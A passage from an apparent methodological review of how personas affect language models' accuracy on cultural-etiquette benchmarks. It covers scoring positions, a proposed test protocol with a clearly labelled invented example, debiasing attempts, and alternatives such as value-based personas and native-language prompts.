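Researchers also have to decide what counts as a correct answer under a persona. Kamruzzaman and colleagues at first accepted no variation between personas, but later accepted variation that the persona justifies.

In the story where Sarah eats with her left hand in India, both positions imply that a thin person and a fat person should answer "no". Under the first position, a well-traveled person and a homebound one should also both answer "no", but under the second, the homebound person might reasonably not know the custom and answer "yes".

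But a homebound person in Delhi would know the custom better than a traveler who has never been to India. The templates don't state where the persona lives, so we can't tell from the prompt whether a gap is warranted. Adding a country to the persona, as Kamruzzaman and colleagues suggest for future work, would help.

The second position also doesn't fit the way the benchmark is scored. Even if "yes" is a faithful answer for a homebound Canadian, it counts as wrong because it doesn't match the gold label. To reward faithful answers, researchers would need to know how homebound Canadians actually reply.

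One objection to the first position is that many norms depend on who people are, such as a custom that may require a man to wait until a woman offers her hand. But that norm applies to the people in the story, and the persona only judges them. A man and a woman who both know the custom should give the same verdict on the same handshake. Likewise, hostility to transgender people in Saudi Arabia doesn't change whether someone else behaved politely as a guest.

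So the first position is right for the question that NormAd and EtiCor test, while the second is right for simulating what particular people would answer. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* makes a similar distinction. It treats differences between demographic groups as expected in survey answers, but counts it as a fault if a model's self-descriptions differ only because of race or gender.

For traits that should affect the score, such as education, Luz de Araujo and colleagues measure how well the personas' actual ranking matches the expected one. They use Kendall's τ, which suits this purpose but ignores the size of the differences. GPT-4o-mini's five education levels on NormAd would get a perfect τ of 1 even though their scores span a tiny range. To avoid reading too much into such cases, they resample the model's answers 10,000 times and report only values whose 95% confidence interval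 excludes zero.

### How to test for a persona gap

Cultural tests of language models can be unstable even when they don't study personas. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions from international surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

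In another experiment, the models chose between cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The prompt told the models to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Khan and colleagues thought the role should not affect which letter the models preferred, but it significantly changed their preferences on three of the six value dimensions.

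The answer options can also create an apparent bias. GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries more than in others when it had to take a side, but when Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, it chose that option for every pair of countries. EtiCor forces a choice between "yes" and "no" while NormAd allows "neutral", so a persona gap on only one of them may come from the options. However, opinion questions have no gold label, and answers to etiquette questions may be more stable.

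A test of the claim about desirability could go in this order:

1. Choose the pairs and predict the direction of each gap before collecting any answers. Khan and colleagues recommend publishing such plans in advance, as many social scientists do. The plan should also name the main measure and any gaps that the persona's experience would justify.
2. Include a no-persona baseline, "a human", and about twenty pairs of arbitrary control personas, such as people with different house numbers.
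3. Use at least six persona templates, with several wordings of the task question and different orders of the options, and report the gap for each template. With one of the three templates that Gupta and colleagues used, GPT-3.5's average loss as a physically disabled person was 53%, compared with 40% over all three.
4. Read a sample of the replies that the scoring program rejected, then report every persona's valid-answer rate, abstention rate and balanced accuracy.
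5. Compare the two personas on the same questions with a paired test such as McNemar's, and correct for the number of pairs.
6. Publish the answer to every question, along with the exact prompts, model versions and settings. Gupta and colleagues promised to release about 1.5 million model outputs. Similar data from the norm study would let readers count the discordant items and check the significance tests.

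The result applies only to the tested model and prompts. Zhou and colleagues tried to use patterns measured with one prompt wording to predict persona effects under a new wording. They predicted the effects significantly better when they fitted new patterns to the new wording, for all six models they tested this way. The old patterns often remained useful when only the prompt's examples or the country changed.

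### An invented example

Suppose a researcher predicts that a model will score higher when playing a thin person than when playing a fat person. The numbers in this example are invented. The test has 400 yes/no questions, of which 240 describe acceptable behaviour and 160 describe unacceptable behaviour. The model answers each question as each persona under seven templates, and the researcher uses the persona's most common reply to each question.

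The model answers 300 questions correctly as the thin persona and 276 as the fat persona, a gap of six points in the predicted direction. But it declines to answer 20 questions as the fat persona and none as the thin persona.

| | Thin | Fat | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 400 questions, with abstentions as errors | 75.0% | 69.0% | +6.0 |
| Accuracy on the 380 questions that both answered | 75.5% | 72.6% | +2.9 |
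| Balanced accuracy on those 380 questions | 73.6% | 71.8% | +1.8 |

Of the 380 shared questions, the thin persona alone answers 36 correctly and the fat persona alone answers 25 correctly. McNemar's test gives a χ² of (11 − 1)² / 61, or 1.64, and a p-value of about 0.20. The thin persona also answers "yes" more often (245 times against 222), and the gap in balanced accuracy is only 1.8 points. Five of the twenty control pairs have a gap at least that large. The thin persona leads under five of the seven templates, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 45% of the time.

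The model treats the two personas differently, but the researcher hasn't shown that it judges manners worse as a fat person. Twenty abstentions against none is far too large a difference to be chance, and it would matter to anyone who used the model in that role. The model's judgement could still differ slightly between the personas. With 61 discordant questions, one persona must lead by 17 questions (4.5 points) for the difference to be significant, so the researcher would need a larger test to detect a gap of two or three points.

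### Attempts to remove the effect

Several teams have tried to correct persona effects, with limited success. Gupta and colleagues added three instructions to GPT-3.5's persona prompts: not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, and to treat the role as being as competent as any human. They tried several wordings of each and tested the best on two pairs of personas, with four datasets per pair. None of the instructions made much difference, and the third widened the gap between the atheist and religious personas.

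Adding relevant expertise to the persona worked much better. For history questions, "a physically disabled person" became "a physically disabled historian". The researcher has to know the subject in advance to do this, and a general instruction to assume expertise was less effective. The improvement suggests that the model had been assuming a level of competence for the persona until the prompt specified one. But adding expertise is no use in a test of cultural knowledge, because the score would then reflect how the model answers as a historian or an etiquette expert.

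The methods that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried helped only models with at least 70 billion parameters. In one of them, the model first answers without a persona, then revises the answer while playing the persona. This method also tends to weaken effects the researchers wanted to keep, such as those of education, probably because the model sticks to its first answer. Someone who only wants to measure knowledge could stop after the first answer.

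Removing mentions of a user's identity from a question works better than telling the model to ignore them. Zhang and colleagues built a system that finds identity terms in a question, asks a model whether each one matters to the answer, and deletes those that don't. Across four benchmarks and three models, the system reduced the variation between identities by an average of 77%.

An instruction not to use the identity was less reliable. It reduced variation by 73% on MMLU-Pro but only by 10% and 11% on two other benchmarks, and it increased variation by 32% on a test of harmful requests. The 73% reduction came almost entirely from one model, GPT-OSS 20B, and the average reduction for the other two models was about 2%.

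Deletion works, unsurprisingly, because it leaves every user with nearly the same prompt. It would also remove the role from a role-playing persona. That is fine for measuring knowledge, but it can't help a developer who needs a chatbot to play a disabled character and still answer questions correctly.

*The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 and found that giving the model a different personality doesn't reliably help either. The paper distinguished a change in tone towards every group from a change in the gap between groups. Measuring accuracy requires the same distinction, because a change that raises every persona's score can leave the gap between two personas as wide as before.

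### Alternatives to identity labels

Researchers who want to simulate people from a culture, rather than test what a model knows, have tried several replacements for labels such as "a Hispanic woman", including less direct signals of identity. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, five open models produced fewer stereotypes, and survey answers closer to those of real groups, when the prompt used a surname or gave the person's traits as answers in an interview. The study didn't measure accuracy on factual questions. Surnames also can't indicate that someone is fat or disabled.

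Country labels have problems too. Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from 15 countries and compared the results with real survey answers. On average, the gap between the models' answers and the human answers was 6.1 times the gap between different countries' answers. An automatically optimised prompt reduced the ratio to 1.9. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models, because a country's combined answers are less extreme than a single reply.

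Personas based on values do better. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) used real people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They turned each person's answers on topics such as religion, family and authority into short descriptions. A model then answered other survey questions as each person, and the researchers averaged the results for each country.

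The tests covered ten countries and several recent model families, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4. For most combinations of model and country, value personas predicted the national average more accurately than country labels or demographic descriptions. The largest improvements were for countries that are probably rare in training data, such as Ghana. Adding a person's nationality to the value description made only a modest further difference.

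These personas have an advantage over labels because they contain real information from the population they are meant to predict. But giving the model that cultural information means they test how it adapts and can't show what it already knew. They also predict averages, not individuals. The models' answers varied less than real people's, so Abels and colleagues had to spread out the predicted probabilities afterwards while holding each average fixed.

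Zhou and colleagues found that choosing the version of a model that responded more strongly to personas could worsen its match with human survey answers. Adjusting how evenly the model spread its probabilities over the answer options mostly fixed this, but the model still made errors in ordering the groups.

Another option is to ask in the local language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, by Jinhee Won and Xinlan Emily Hu, compares this with an English prompt to answer as a "native speaker". Won and Hu gave eight models, including GPT-5.5, 600 requests for personal advice and tested 12 languages besides English. When the models had to pick a course of action, they recommended confrontation 34.1% of the time in English without a persona, 32.3% in English as a native speaker and 28.8% in the native language. The persona moved the answers only about a third as far as the language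 did. Two other wordings of the persona gave results in the same direction. Won and Hu didn't collect advice from real speakers, so it is unclear which method produces more realistic advice.

NormAd and EtiCor are both in English, and translating them might bring out knowledge that English prompts miss. But models are less fluent in some languages, and in the Igbo test one of them often wrote broken text. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates fluency from access to cultural knowledge by asking both cultural and general questions in English and in the local language. The change on general questions reflects fluency, so subtracting it from the change on cultural questions leaves the effect of language on access to cultural knowledge. If switching from English lowered a model's score by ten points on general questions but only four on cultural ones, the local language would have a six-point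 advantage that poor fluency had hidden. The paper compares estimates of ability that allow for each question's difficulty, because raw accuracy on two different sets of questions isn't comparable.

The same subtraction would work for personas. If a model scored five points lower on both table manners and chemistry when playing a disabled person, the drop would not be specific to cultural knowledge.
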